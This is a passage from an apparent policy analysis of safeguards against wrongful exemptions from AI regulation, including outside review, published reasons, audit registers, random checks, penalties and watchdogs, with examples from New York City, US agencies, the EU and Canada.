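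One safeguard is to have someone else make the decision. An outside authority can still accept some requests, as the Commission's record under the Digital Markets Act shows. But outside decisions take time and staff, so they suit a few powerful systems better than thousands of small ones. Moving the decision to a more senior person inside the same organisation seems to achieve less. The US Department of Homeland Security cleared a similar share of its listed uses whether or not its chief AI officer had to decide personally. Langevin (2026) adds in *Who Governs Government AI?* that some chief AI officers hold a second job and have little support.

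Requiring **published reasons** is probably the easiest improvement. If New York employers had to file one sentence saying that they use a scoring tool and why the law does not cover it, silence would no longer be ambiguous, because an employer that used one without filing would be in breach. Short reasons let outsiders catch inconsistencies in US health inventories, but the EU has dropped such reasons from its register.

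Where employers publish their audits also matters. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city has no central collection. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. A central register would prevent these problems at little cost to employers, but someone would have to enforce it. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which nearly half of US agencies had not published a required AI inventory.

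An expiry date on exemptions is one safeguard, because software and the people who use it change. Canada's rule sensibly requires reassessment both on a schedule and when the system's function changes. Yearly renewal alone can turn into copying last year's form. No one has measured how many wrong exemptions renewal catches.

**Outside audits.** New York City's experience shows that a formally independent audit can still provide little information. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access a system and what evidence to collect. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that lacked data on many applicants' race or sex. They calculated that tools that appeared to pass the four-fifths rule could often fail it once those applicants were accounted for. The employer also chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator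 could assign auditors instead, which would weaken their incentive to please the employer but require a fund and an administrator.

US agencies can draw their independent reviewers from their own staff, and OMB does not require independent review when an agency determines that an AI use is not high-impact.

**Random checks.** In the example of the 100 systems, suppose an authority reviews all 42 exempted systems, each review costs a tenth of full compliance, and the reviews catch three of the six wrong exemptions. The reviews cost 4.2C and prevent 3H of harm, so they are worthwhile if H is above 1.4C. With them, the exemption is worthwhile as long as H is below 10.6C, up from 6C, because fewer dangerous systems stay exempt.

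Checking a random third of exemptions would cost a third as much as checking them all and would catch, on average, one wrong exemption instead of three. It would also deter other wrong exemptions, since no owner would know whose would be checked next. New York instead waited for complaints from people who had no way of knowing they had grounds to complain.

**Penalties.** Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators begin with persuasion and escalate towards severe sanctions against firms that do not cooperate. They argue that the more severe the final sanction is, the less often a regulator should need it. The EU's leniency towards honest mistakes fits this approach. It encourages companies to correct errors, but only if they expect someone to find them. Braithwaite concedes in *Responsive regulation and developing economies* (2005) that "big sticks are expensive", since a regulator needs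 lawyers and evidence to make a severe threat believable.

Fining a US agency would mostly move public money from one account to another. Making the agency switch off a wrongly exempted system would probably be a harsher penalty, though it would also hurt people who depend on the service.

**Watchdogs.** A regulator that works closely with an industry may start to share its outlook. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public-interest groups a formal role in enforcement. Volunteers already do some of this work. Cornell's students and the American Civil Liberties Union produced the lists that New York's regulator used, and the Midas Project brought the complaint about OpenAI's coding model. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups influence regulation. Watchdogs also have their own interests, and they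 tend to pursue famous companies. They cannot investigate an exemption that nobody has disclosed, so a right to complain would achieve little in New York without a register.
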